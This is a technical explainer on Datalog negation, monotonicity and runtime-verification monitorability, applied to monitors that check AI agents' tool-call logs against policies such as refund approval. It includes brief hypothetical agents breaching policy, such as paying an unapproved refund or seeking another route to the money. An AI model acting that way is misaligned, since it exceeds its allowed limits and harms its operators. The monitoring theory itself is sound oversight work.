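# Negation in Datalog rules over unfinished agent runs: when violation verdicts change and how to make them final

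## What does "not" mean in a rule checked against an agent's log?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can read files, send emails or pay out refunds, and the software around it usually logs each step. Organisations that deploy agents can check the log against their policies. They can write these checks in Datalog, a database query language in which rules derive new facts from recorded facts.

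Many policies are violated when something is missing, such as the approval for a refund or the receipt for a payment. Datalog expresses this condition with "not", and it counts anything that does not follow from the log as false. On a finished log, this usually gives the answer the rule's writer intended. But while the agent is still working, a missing approval may arrive two steps later, and the rule then no longer yields a violation.

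### The log as a growing set of facts

A *run* is one execution of an agent, from its first event to its last, and a *trace* is the ordered record of those events. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines a trace as a finite sequence of tool calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor (a program that checks a run as it happens) on a similar record, which adds a success-or-error status to each event and stores the order of events as facts too.

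Take a customer-service agent that handles two orders, a and b. In Datalog its trace could look like this:

```
approval(1, a).
refund(2, a).
refund(3, b).
receipt(4, a).
approval(5, b).
receipt(6, b).
run_end(7).
```

The first argument is the event's position and the second is the order. For order a, a supervisor approves the refund before the agent pays it. For order b, the agent pays first, and the approval comes two events later. The last fact marks the end of the run.

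A monitor that checks the log after event 3 has only three of these facts. They form a *prefix* of the trace, and any longer trace that begins with them is an *extension*. The seven-event trace above is one extension. Another is a run that crashes at event 4 with no approval for b. Both begin with the same three facts, so the monitor cannot yet distinguish them. As long as the log arrives complete and in order, new facts are added only at the end. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of growth, in which each command the agent executes appends to a Datalog program.

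### Rules and recursion

A Datalog rule has a head and a body, with the sign `:-` between them, which reads as "if":

```
approved(O) :- approval(S, O).
```

Words that start with a capital letter are variables, and a comma in the body means "and". Under the rule, an order O is approved if the log contains an approval of O at some position S. Here `approval` is an input relation, whose facts come from the log, and `approved` is a derived relation, whose facts come from rules.

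A relation may also appear in its own definition, which is what sets Datalog apart from simpler query languages. *Datalog*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases* by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, introduces the idea with the Paris Metro on a day of strike, when some connections are missing. Two rules suffice to find every station that a passenger can still reach:

```
reachable(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
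reachable(X, Y) :- link(X, Z), reachable(Z, Y).
```

Suppose trains run from Odéon to St.-Michel and from St.-Michel to Châtelet. The first rule makes Châtelet reachable from St.-Michel. The second combines that new fact with the link from Odéon and makes Châtelet reachable from Odéon. The engine keeps applying the rules until they yield nothing new. The result is the smallest set of facts that satisfies them. The same two rules can trace which documents influenced an email in an agent's log if we replace the train links with facts like "this tool result fed into that message".

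So far an extra fact can only help. If another line opens at noon, more stations become reachable and none drops out. That changes with a rule for stations that a passenger *cannot* reach:

```
cut_off(X, Y) :- station(X), station(Y), not reachable(X, Y).
```

On the textbook's strike day, no train continues from Concorde towards F. D. Roosevelt, so under the rule, F. D. Roosevelt is cut off from Odéon. Adding one link between those two stations removes that fact, which illustrates what the textbook's chapter *Negation in Datalog* means by "negation destroys monotonicity".

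### Which uses of "not" have a clear meaning

Negation combined with recursion can also leave a program without a clear meaning. If an order counts as held unless someone released it, and as released unless someone held it, the rules fit either answer equally well. The usual remedy is *stratified negation*. The rule writer arranges the relations in layers, and a rule may negate only relations in lower layers, which the engine has finished computing. Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, describe the principle as negating only relations "whose meaning is fixed beforehand".

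To test whether a program is stratified, we can draw an arrow from each relation to every derived relation whose rules use it, and mark the arrow if the use is negated. The program is stratified exactly when no loop of arrows contains a marked one. Some programs can be layered in several ways, but *Negation in Datalog* proves that all of them give the same result. *A Datalog Primer* (Wijsen, 2020) adds that stratified programs run in polynomial time, so re-evaluating them after every event is at least feasible.

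Stratification fixes only the order in which an engine computes relations from a single set of facts. When the log grows, the engine starts again from a larger set, and the lower layers may change. A stratified rule therefore has exactly one answer on each prefix, but that answer can differ between prefixes.

### The closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named and defended the *closed-world assumption*, the convention that a missing fact counts as false. An airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that it does not fly that route. Storing the negative facts too would be impractical because they vastly outnumber the positive ones. Reiter therefore treats the database as shorthand for a larger one that also contains "not P" for every fact P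 that does not follow from the entries.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry shows nothing about whether the fact is true. Reiter gives the example of a small table of which teachers teach which students. Under the open-world assumption, the question "who does not teach student B?" returns no names, because the table never states that anyone does *not* teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers with no entry for B, which is surely what the questioner wanted.

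Reiter stated that the convention requires total knowledge of the domain, so it is not permissible if someone is unsure whether a particular teacher taught a particular student. He thought most applications met this condition, which seems fair for airline timetables.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes the rule of the same name, which lets a query-answering program infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified the rule by reading each definition as complete, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a user who lists only the light switches that are up, so the system takes every other switch to be down. This works only if the user left a switch out because it is down, not because nobody had checked it yet.

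For facts that come straight from the log, such as approvals, Reiter's assumption and Clark's rule give the same answers. They can differ when a relation appears in its own definition. Given only the rule "p if p", Reiter's assumption makes p false because nothing proves it, while Clark's completed definition, "p if and only if p", allows p to be either true or false. Datalog also makes p false, since the smallest set of facts that satisfies the rule does not contain p. Clark's version makes the problem with a prefix easier to see. After event 3 of the refund run, the completed definition of `approval` amounts to "the approvals are exactly this one: order a, at position 1". After event 5 it amounts to "the approvals are exactly these two", which contradicts the first statement. Both statements were true when the engine used them if "the approvals" means those so far, but the first was already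 false if it means all the approvals of the run.

A missing fact in a prefix can therefore mean "never" or "not yet", and Datalog's "not" doesn't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues state explicitly, for agents, that concluding something is absent is sound only if the record is complete. A prefix can contain everything that has happened so far but not what happens later, so the risk of a wrong verdict depends on which part of the run the negated condition covers.

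### Three rules for refunds

Three *violation rules*, that is, rules whose derived facts name breaches of a policy, make the difference visible. Each needs a helper relation.

```
% A: a refunded order has no approval at any time
approved(O) :- approval(S, O).
violation_a(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved(O).

% B: a refund has no earlier approval
approved_before(O, T) :- refund(T, O), approval(S, O), S < T.
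violation_b(O) :- refund(T, O), not approved_before(O, T).

% C: a refund has no later receipt
receipted_after(O, T) :- refund(T, O), receipt(S, O), S > T.
violation_c(O) :- refund(T, O), not receipted_after(O, T).
```

Rule A uses a helper relation because it has to express "there is no position with an approval of O". A version that picks some position S in the log and tests `not approval(S, O)` expresses "there is a position without an approval of O", which is true of almost any order. Order a would count as a violation merely because event 2 is something other than its approval. Reiter gives a smaller example of the same problem. His database holds a single fact, P(a, a), over two objects a and b. Asking which x lack P with *at least one* y returns both objects, while asking which x have P with *no* y returns only b. The helper relation first finds the orders that have an approval at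 some position, and the "not" then applies to that result.

All three rules are stratified, with the helper in the lower layer and the violation above it. The example assumes at most one refund per order. If an order can have several, the head of each rule should also include the position T, so that each violation identifies a particular refund.

Running the rules afresh after every event gives these violations:

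| After event | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approval(a) | none | none | none |
| 2 refund(a) | none | none | a |
| 3 refund(b) | b | b | a, b |
| 4 receipt(a) | b | b | b |
| 5 approval(b) | none | b | b |
| 6 receipt(b) | none | b | none |
| 7 run_end | none | b | none |

Under rule A, order b becomes a violation at event 3, because the agent has paid the refund and the log holds no approval. When the approval arrives at event 5, `approved(b)` can be derived and the violation disappears. A check run at event 4 would therefore report a violation that the finished trace does not contain.

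Rule B also derives a violation for b at event 3, and that violation is permanent. It would go away only if `approved_before(b, 3)` could be derived, which requires an approval of b at position 1 or 2, and other events already occupy both positions. The approval at position 5 comes too late, as would any other event the run might still add.

Rule C's verdicts change the most. It yields a violation for every refund at the moment the agent pays it, since a later receipt cannot exist yet. The violation for order a appears at event 2 and disappears at event 4, and the one for order b appears at event 3 and disappears at event 6. By the end of the run, rule C has flagged both orders at some point, although neither breached the policy.

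The last row matches the row above it because none of the three rules mentions `run_end`. Event 7 makes the entries final, since another refund could still have followed event 6 but nothing can follow the end of the run. Had the run ended straight after event 5, order b would have permanently remained a violation under rule C, and the column would have looked the same as it did when the receipt had yet to arrive.

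### One English sentence, two rules

A written policy would probably state the first two rules in the same words, "refunds need approval", and both rules are faithful to that sentence. If approval is a sign-off that the accounts must contain by the end of the day, rule A is right and the run complies. If approval is permission to spend the money, rule B is right, and the agent paid out on order b without permission, whatever the supervisor did afterwards.

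The two rules give the same result after each of the first four events and differ only at event 5. A test won't show the difference if its log stops earlier or if every approval comes before its refund. People tend to write tests of the second kind first.

The verdict also depends on when the engine evaluates the rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that denies a protected call with no approval on record. It has the same form as rule A, but the paper's system evaluates it just before the call, when only earlier approvals can exist, so it works like rule B. Running the same rule over the log an hour later could give a different verdict.

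### Final and provisional verdicts

A rule is *monotone in the trace* if every fact it derives still holds after more events are added to the end of the trace. Rules A and C are not monotone in the trace, but rule B is, even though it contains a "not". A database theorist would still call rule B non-monotone, because inserting an approval of b at position 1 would cancel the violation. The narrower definition ignores such insertions because a trace grows only at its end.

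A data stream, like an agent's log, grows at one end. Law, Wang and Zaniolo (2011), in *Relational Languages and Data Models for Continuous Queries*, prove that a query can deliver its answers without waiting for the end of the input exactly when it is monotonic. An ordinary SQL average is not monotonic. It returns nothing until the last row is in, because any further row could change the result.

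Monotonicity is a property of a rule, and finality is the corresponding property of a single result at a single moment. A verdict is *final* if no extension of the run can change it, and otherwise it is *provisional*. The violation for order b under rule B is final from event 3 onward, but at event 3 the violation for the same order under rule A is provisional.

A result with no violations can also change as the run continues, even under a monotone rule. After event 2, neither approval rule yields a violation, but after event 3 both do. Under rule B, a violation stays once it is derived, but later refunds can still violate the rule.

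This matters most when an operator uses the output to block actions. Blocking based on rule C would stop every refund the agent tried to make. Blocking based on rule A would stop the refund of b at event 3, even if the supervisor was going to approve it at event 5. Correcting the verdict later would not restore the run that would have happened. By then, the customer may have left, or the agent may have tried another way to get the money.

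Alerts are easier to take back, but false ones still do some harm. If rule C triggered alerts, the person on call would get one about order a at event 2 and another about order b at event 3, then find both receipts in the log a few events later. After a week of this, few people would open the third alert promptly, even when the receipt for that order never comes.

Two auditors with the same rules and the same run will disagree if one copied the log after event 4 and the other after event 7. The first finds that order b breaks all three rules, while the second finds that it breaks only rule B, and neither has made a mistake. A count of violations across a thousand runs, some of them still in progress, combines early verdicts like the first auditor's with later ones like the second's, so it will change from one day to the next even if no agent starts anything new.

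## Which verdicts are final, and which can still change?

In the refund run, the violation that rule B derived for order b at event 3 was final, while rule A's violation for the same order disappeared at event 5. Working this out by hand for every rule and event would be tedious. Database theorists have studied which rules are monotone, meaning that they never lose a derived fact when their input grows. Researchers in runtime verification, the study of monitors for running systems, have studied which policies allow a final verdict. A short proof connects the two by showing that the policies whose violations always become final are the ones that a monotone test can check.

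### Monotone in the facts, monotone in the trace

*Datalog with Negation and Monotonicity* (Ketsman and Koch, 2020) uses the standard database definition, under which a query q is monotone if, for any two databases I and J, I ⊆ J implies q(I) ⊆ q(J). Adding a fact, whatever it is, never removes an answer. We call a rule with this property *monotone in the facts*.

The definition covers every possible addition because in many systems facts arrive in no particular order. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two tasks on data spread over several machines, each of which has only part of the data. The first is finding deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock the other holds. A machine that finds such a cycle can report it at once, because further information cannot undo the cycle. The second is finding garbage, meaning stored objects that no chain of references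 connects to the running program. A machine that finds no chain to an object has to wait, because another machine may hold the missing reference.

If an agent's log arrives complete and in order, it grows only at its end, so a weaker condition than monotonicity in the facts is enough to make a violation final. R(u) denotes the violations that a rule derives from a prefix u, and uv denotes u extended by further events v. The rule is monotone in the trace if R(u) ⊆ R(uv) for every u and v. A rule that is monotone in the facts is also monotone in the trace, because uv contains all the facts of u.

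Rule B is a counterexample to the converse. It is not monotone in the facts, because inserting an approval before the refund would cancel the violation.

Appended events cannot cancel a violation of rule B. If the refund is at position T, the approval would need a position before T, but every appended event has a position after T. Rule B is therefore monotone in the trace. This holds only if the log arrives in order. If an approval from position 1 can arrive late, rule B's violations are provisional too.

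*Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) also weakens the definition in this way, for networks whose machines can conclude that certain facts do not exist. Such machines can answer some seemingly non-monotone queries without coordinating, and the more they can conclude about absent facts, the weaker the monotonicity they need. The position numbers in an ordered log provide this kind of information, because once event 3 is in the log, no new fact about positions 1 and 2 can appear.

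### A test that counts negations

Rule authors can sometimes show that a rule is monotone without writing a proof, using the diagram from the stratification check, where marked arrows stand for negated uses. For each input relation, they follow every route to the violation and count the marked arrows on each one. If all the counts are even, the rule is monotone in the facts, and therefore in the trace. If any count is odd, the rule might not be monotone, but the count doesn't prove that it isn't.

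The test works because each "not" reverses the direction of change. When the log grows, a relation that uses it without negation can only gain facts. A relation that negates a growing relation can lose facts, and one that negates a shrinking relation can only gain them. Recursion doesn't affect the test, because the loops of a stratified program contain no marked arrows and repeating a loop leaves the count unchanged. Authors can ignore comparisons such as `S < T` and tables that stay fixed during the run.

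Rule A has one route from `refund` with no marks and one from `approval` with a single mark, so the test gives a warning. Rules B and C get warnings as well. A rule can contain "not" and still pass, though. Suppose an operator splits a password into parts and forbids the agent to read all of them:

```
% D: the agent has read every part of a split password
seen(P) :- read(S, P).
some_unseen :- part(P), not seen(P).
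violation_d :- not some_unseen.
```

The table `part` lists the parts and does not change during the run. The only route from `read` goes through two negations, so rule D passes the test. This is correct, because once the agent has read every part, no later event can undo that. If the operator could add parts during the run, `part` would be a growing input with one negation on its route, and the test would correctly produce a warning, because a new, unread part would cancel the violation.

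Rules like D are less common than one might expect from the arithmetic. Datalog requires every variable in a negated condition to appear in a non-negated condition too, which supplies the candidate values. If the source of those values grows with the log, the path from it to the violation usually contains an odd number of negations. In practice, the rules that pass either have no negation or apply their double negations to fixed tables.

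| Rule | Inputs with an odd count | Monotone in the facts | Monotone in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval at any time | approval | no | no |
| B: no earlier approval | approval, refund | no | yes |
| C: no later receipt | receipt, refund | no | no |
| D: all parts read | none | yes | yes |

The warning for rule B is a false alarm if the log arrives in order. The comparison `S < T` makes rule B monotone in the trace, but the test checks only which relations a rule uses and does not include comparisons. Rules B and C have almost the same diagram, but they differ in the direction of one inequality, which determines whether their violations are final.

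False alarms also occur when the order of arrival is irrelevant. Ketsman and Koch describe a program whose input is a network of one-way links. It returns the link from a to b if that link belongs to a complete triangle, a → b → c → a, or to two incomplete triangles, one missing only the link back to a and the other missing only the link out of b. The rules use "not" to find the missing links. If one of those links arrives later, the condition that relied on its absence fails, but its triangle is now complete, so the program still returns the link from a to b. The program is therefore monotone in the facts, although the test flags it. Ketsman and Koch also prove that some monotone queries have a Datalog program with negation but none without it, so it is not always possible to avoid the false alarm by rewriting the program without "not".

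### Why no exact test exists

A better test could catch some of these cases, but no test can be right about every rule. To see why, take two arbitrary Datalog programs without negation that read the same input, and call their output relations `p1` and `p2`. Add one rule:

```
alarm(X) :- p1(X), not p2(X), not switched_off.
```

Here `switched_off` becomes true when the log contains a switch-off event, which neither program uses. If every answer in `p1` is also in `p2` on every possible log, the rule never derives an alarm, so it is trivially monotone. Otherwise, on some log, `p1` has an answer that `p2` lacks. The rule derives an alarm on that log, and appending the switch-off event removes it, so the rule is not monotone.

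An exact test for monotonicity would therefore also decide whether the answers of one negation-free Datalog program always lie within those of another, which no algorithm can do for all pairs of programs. The argument covers both kinds of monotonicity, because any finite database can be written as a sequence of events. *Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)* (Zinn, Green and Ludäscher, 2013) uses the same "p1 and not p2" pattern to prove several other questions about Datalog programs undecidable. Ketsman and Koch show that monotonicity in the facts is undecidable even for programs that negate only input relations.

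This limits automatic tools more than it limits people. The proof for rule B took a few sentences, and most policy rules are about as simple. Hellerstein and Alvaro accept a cautious check in Bloom, their programming language for distributed systems. Its analysis certifies programs that use only monotone constructs and leaves the rest to the programmer.

### Verdicts that change once, and verdicts that keep changing

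A rule that is not monotone can still produce final verdicts. Consider the verdict on a whole run, which is "violated" if the rule currently derives at least one violation and "clean" otherwise. Under rule B, this verdict can change only once, from clean to violated. Some rules do the opposite:

```
% E: the agent has not read the refund policy
policy_read :- read(S, refund_policy).
violation_e :- not policy_read.
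```

Rule E derives a violation from the empty log. The violation disappears when the agent first opens the policy, and it cannot return because no later event can undo the opening. A monitor that uses rule E can never report a final violation while the agent is still working, but it can report final compliance.

Rule C's verdict on the whole run can change any number of times, because new orders keep coming. If an agent pays refunds one at a time and gets a receipt for each, the run is in violation after every payment and clean after every receipt. If such a run never ends, the verdict never settles. The verdict on a single order changes at most twice, assuming one refund per order, so an operator who needs final verdicts from rule C during the run should check each order separately.

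A verdict that depends on n tests, each of which changes at most once, changes at most n times. For example, suppose a policy is violated whenever rule B or rule E derives a violation. Its verdict starts as "violated", becomes "clean" if the agent reads the policy, and may become "violated" again if the agent later pays an unapproved refund. After that it cannot change.

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

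Runtime verification starts from the policy rather than the rule. It treats the policy as a *property*, meaning the set of all complete runs that comply. The classical theory assumes that runs are endless. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops.

A prefix is a *bad prefix* if every run that begins with it violates the property, and a *good prefix* if every such run satisfies it. For the policy behind rule B, the first three events of the refund run are a bad prefix. Any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, and the same holds for good prefixes. As a result, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, a monitor built as a finite-state machine never leaves a state with a definite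 verdict.

Alpern and Schneider define a *safety property* as one in which every violating run has a bad prefix. Safety here concerns timing, not how much harm a violation causes. Their examples include first-come-first-served service, where the "bad thing" is serving a request before an earlier one. This happens at an identifiable moment, and they call it "irremediable" because nothing later can make up for it. "No refund without an earlier approval" is also a safety property.

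A *co-safety property* is the counterpart of a safety property. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines it as a property for which every satisfying run has a good prefix, meaning one that guarantees the property however the run continues. For "The agent reads the refund policy at some point", the run up to and including the first reading is a good prefix.

Alpern and Schneider's other main class is *liveness*, where every prefix can still be extended to a run that complies. "The agent reads the policy at some point" is both a liveness property and a co-safety property. "Every refund is eventually followed by a receipt" is a liveness property but not a co-safety property, because a run that has complied so far can always continue with a refund that never gets a receipt.

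Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so policy writers can separate what a monitor can catch from what it cannot. Take the policy "the agent makes no payment until a supervisor approves, and the supervisor does approve at some point". The ban on early payments is a safety property, so a monitor can report any breach as final. The requirement that approval eventually comes is a liveness property. While the run continues, a monitor cannot conclude from the log that approval will never come.

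### Monotone rules and safety properties

Monotone rules correspond to safety properties. Let P be the set of runs on which a given rule, monotone in the trace, never derives a violation. If a run is outside P, the rule derives a violation on some prefix u of that run. Because the rule is monotone, the violation remains on every extension of u. Every run that begins with u is therefore outside P, so u is a bad prefix. Since every run outside P has a bad prefix, P is a safety property.

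An operator who treats the first alarm from a non-monotone rule as final is also enforcing a safety property, but perhaps not the intended one. Rule C flags every refund at first, so the operator would be enforcing the policy "no refunds".

Conversely, every safety property has a monotone test, which checks whether a prefix is bad. The test is monotone because every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and it detects every violation because every violating run has a bad prefix. This test need not be a Datalog rule. There are as many safety properties as real numbers but only countably many programs, so most safety properties have no program that checks them. People can write down only a small part of these properties as policies.

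Even a correct monotone rule may detect a violation late. Suppose one clause of a policy requires the agent to delete its copy immediately after every export of customer data, and another forbids it to delete anything. After an export, the next event must break the policy, because a deletion breaks the ban and any other event breaks the duty to delete. The export therefore completes a bad prefix, but two rules that check the clauses separately derive a violation only after the next event.

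Kupferman and Vardi study this delay for formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". One of their examples requires that at every moment, either p holds or q will be both true and false at the next moment. A single moment without p is already a bad prefix, but recognising this requires noticing that q cannot be both true and false. They call a bad prefix *informative* if it contains the whole explanation of the violation, which this one does not.

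To catch every violation at the earliest moment, a monitor must recognise all bad prefixes, and Kupferman and Vardi show that a finite-state machine that does this may have to be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For natural formulas, a machine that recognises at least one bad prefix of each violating run is no harder to build than the standard machine for the formula. They conclude that this second machine offers almost all the benefit. This is convincing for their purpose, checking a system's design before anyone uses it, where finding an error one step later does no harm. With a live agent, the delay can do harm. In the export example, the data has already left if the monitor is one event late.

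One advantage of LTL over Datalog is that a program can always decide whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can be very slow on long formulas. LTL also has a counterpart to the negation-counting test. Sistla showed, as Kupferman and Vardi recount, that a formula expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are "always" and "next" and it negates only basic statements.

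### When a final verdict is out of reach

Some properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties but still allow final verdicts. Suppose a property requires that every refund have an earlier approval and that the agent read the refund policy at some point. An agent that runs forever, issues only approved refunds and never reads the policy violates this property, but no prefix of its run proves the violation. No prefix can prove compliance either, because an unapproved refund may still follow. A final verdict remains possible after every prefix, because a single unapproved refund would prove a violation.

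Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a property *monitorable* if every prefix can be extended to a good or a bad prefix. They call a prefix "ugly" if no extension leads to a final verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. If all extensions of a prefix comply with a safety property, the prefix is already good. Otherwise, some extension violates the property, and a monitor that follows it far enough reaches a bad prefix. The argument for co-safety is the same with the roles of compliance and violation swapped.

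Researchers have also defined "monitorable" in several other ways, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) sorts into a hierarchy. The paper attributes the weakest useful definition to Pnueli and Zaks, under which a property is monitorable if at least one prefix, good or bad, settles it. An example is the policy "the agent's second event is a hand-over to a human, or the agent files infinitely many status reports". A hand-over at event 2 satisfies the policy permanently, but if event 2 is anything else, no later prefix can settle it. The policy is therefore monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under that of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart.

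The stricter definition by Bauer and his co-authors still guarantees only that a final verdict remains possible. The combined policy above is monitorable, yet an agent that keeps paying approved refunds forever and never opens the refund policy will never receive a final verdict. A property guarantees a final verdict on every endless run only if it is both safety and co-safety. Amjad and colleagues call this strong monitorability. "The first event is a login" qualifies, but few policies of practical interest do.

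"Every refund is eventually followed by a receipt" fails all these tests on endless runs, because no prefix can settle whether the run complies. Any prefix can be continued with a receipt for every open refund, after which the agent reads files forever and pays no more refunds. That run complies, so the prefix is not bad. The same prefix can also be continued with a new refund, after which the agent only reads files forever. That run violates the policy, so the prefix is not good either. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument for the general pattern in which every request must eventually be acknowledged, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it.

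The policy behind rule A has the same problem. A supervisor can still approve every order refunded so far, and the agent can always refund another order that nobody ever approves.

The receipt policy is not monitorable, even though the requirement for each individual refund is. "The refund of order b gets a receipt" is a co-safety property, so its verdict becomes final once the receipt is issued. The policy combines such requirements for an unlimited number of refunds, and an infinite combination of monitorable properties may not be monitorable. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with the properties "event a occurs at least once", "at least twice" and so on. Each is monitorable, but together they require a to occur infinitely often, which no finite log can confirm or rule out.

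These results assume that a monitor never takes back a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) notes that monitors can monitor every property in a weaker sense if they may also give revocable verdicts.

### Should the theory assume that runs end?

Most agent runs end, and several recent systems for agents and chatbots use logics for finite traces rather than endless ones. *AgentLTL* defines a trace as a finite sequence. *SpecGuard* (2026), which monitors for attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards over several messages, uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. The stated reason is that LTLf evaluates the conversation observed so far, without assumptions about future turns.

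Amjad and colleagues argue for keeping infinite traces in monitoring because a running system's behaviour continues, even though the observation is finite. Logics such as LTLf describe completed runs, so applying one to a prefix treats the run as though it had stopped there. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, which satisfies the property that the light is on infinitely often. But the finite-trace verdict depends only on the last observation, so it is "false" whenever the observer stops while the light is off.

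Datalog's "not" has the same weakness. After event 3 of the refund run, LTLf gives "false" for "every refund is eventually followed by a receipt", and rule C reports two violations. Both results are correct if the run is over, but premature if it is not. *SpecGuard*'s reason is therefore sound for a verdict on the conversation so far, but not for one on the whole conversation. The difference matters less for a safety property, because a violation proved on a prefix remains on every extension.

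A monitor can work with finite traces without treating a prefix as a complete run. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) assumes that every run is finite but also considers how the current prefix could continue. A violation is permanent only if every finite continuation also violates the formula. Safety keeps its usual meaning in this setting, so a violation of a safety property is always permanent. The paper notes that the monitor can therefore skip checking whether a later event might repair it.

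The remaining difference is whether another event is guaranteed. In endless runs it is, so "the second event is an approval" always gets a final verdict after two events. If a run can stop without notice after its first event, the monitor may wait forever for the second. Amjad and colleagues report that when runs can be either finite or endless, with nothing to mark the end, only trivial properties guarantee a final verdict on every run.

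Agents crash and hit time limits, so assuming that another event will come is risky. Finite traces with a recorded end seem the better model for ordinary agent runs. The infinite-trace results are still useful for agents that work for weeks or have no planned end, because they identify the policies for which an operator may never get a final verdict.

### What an end-of-run event changes

A recorded `run_end` gives a final answer for every rule, because nothing can follow it. For the seven-event refund run, the verdicts become final at these points:

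| Rule | Order a | Order b | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean, event 1 | clean, event 5 | clean, event 7 |
| B | clean, event 1 | violated, event 3 | violated, event 3 |
| C | clean, event 4 | clean, event 6 | clean, event 7 |

Under rules A and B, order a is safe from event 1 onward, before the agent has paid anything, because the approval is already in the log. Rule C's verdicts on single orders become final when the receipts arrive, provided each order has at most one refund. Under rules A and C, a clean verdict on the whole run cannot become final until `run_end`.

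If every run is certain to end with such an event, the classes from the theory of endless runs no longer distinguish policies. Every property is monitorable because every prefix can be extended until the run ends. Every property is also a safety property because a complete violating run is a bad prefix of itself. The policies still differ in how early the shortest bad prefix comes. It ends with the unapproved refund for rule B, but it is the complete run for rule C, since a receipt could arrive at any time before the run ends.

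Making rule C wait for `run_end` makes it monotone in the trace, but does not make its verdict final any sooner. Suppose the agent pays a refund at event 3, works on other orders for two hours and stops without getting a receipt. The violation becomes final two hours after the payment, and by then the payee may be unreachable. If the policy instead required the agent to make a backup after deleting a database, the data might be gone by then.

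Abate and colleagues describe the same problem in physical systems. By the time a monitor detects a coming violation, the system may already be in a state from which no sequence of inputs can satisfy the specification. They therefore restrict their method to safety properties and check proposed inputs before the system carries them out.

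## What should a monitor report while the answer is still open?

For each prefix, a Datalog engine reports only whether the rule derives a violation. After event 3 of the refund run, rules B and C both derive a violation for order b. B's violation is final and C's disappears at event 6, but the two look the same in the output. Researchers in runtime verification have proposed schemes with three or four verdicts that distinguish such cases.

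### True, false or inconclusive

The simplest scheme adds one value. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, describe it under the name LTL3. It uses ordinary LTL formulas but evaluates them on a finite prefix. For a formula φ and a prefix u, the verdict is

- *true* if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w,
- *false* if uw violates φ for every infinite continuation w,
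- *inconclusive*, or "?", in all other cases.

Good prefixes therefore get "true", bad prefixes get "false", and everything else gets "?".

The two definite verdicts never change, because every extension of a good prefix is good and every extension of a bad prefix is bad. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) prove a more general form of this in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* and check their proofs in the Isabelle proof assistant.

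Bauer and his co-authors judge such schemes by several maxims, two of which concern the future. Under *impartiality*, a monitor must not give a definite verdict while some continuation would still lead to a different one. Under *anticipation*, it must give a definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree. LTL3 meets both by construction. A scheme with only two values, such as a Datalog rule evaluated on a prefix, cannot be impartial because it has to answer "true" or "false" even when both outcomes are possible.

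Amjad and colleagues suggest reading the third value, "?", as the absence of a truth value. They show why a monitor that keeps only the verdicts on the two halves of a policy cannot work out the verdict on the whole when both are "?". On the empty log, both halves of the policy "the agent reads a file at some point, or does something other than reading a file at some point" are inconclusive, but the whole policy is true because the first event will satisfy one half or the other. Both halves of "the agent reads a file at some point, or sends an email at some point" are also inconclusive on the empty log, but so is the whole policy.

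### Splitting "inconclusive" in two

For "every refund is eventually followed by a receipt", LTL3 gives "?" as long as the run continues. The operator sees the same symbol whether every receipt is in the log or fifty are missing. Bauer and his co-authors call this situation ugly and designed a four-valued scheme, RV-LTL, to improve on it.

RV-LTL keeps LTL3's "true" and "false". Where LTL3 gives "?", RV-LTL evaluates the formula again with a finite-trace logic that treats the prefix as a complete run. The verdict is *presumably true* if the prefix satisfies the formula under that logic, and *presumably false* otherwise. This also fixes a defect of LTL3, which can give "?" to both a formula and its negation, whereas RV-LTL always gives them opposite values.

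For the refund rules, a Datalog engine already does the second evaluation, because it treats the prefix as complete when running rule C. The four-valued verdict therefore consists of the rule's current output plus whether any extension of the prefix could still change that output.

### Temporary and permanent verdicts

Business-process monitoring arrived at almost the same four values by assuming that every run ends. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define them as follows for a prefix u:

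- *permanently satisfied*: u satisfies the policy, and so does every finite extension,
- *temporarily satisfied*: u satisfies the policy, but some finite extension violates it,
- *temporarily violated*: u violates the policy, but some finite extension satisfies it,
- *permanently violated*: u violates the policy, and so does every finite extension.

Every prefix falls into exactly one of these classes, and at the end of the run every verdict is permanent. The paper applies the scheme to DECLARE, a language for constraints on business processes. DECLARE also inspired the specification language of *AgentLTL*, so extending the scheme from ticket bookings to tool calls takes little change.

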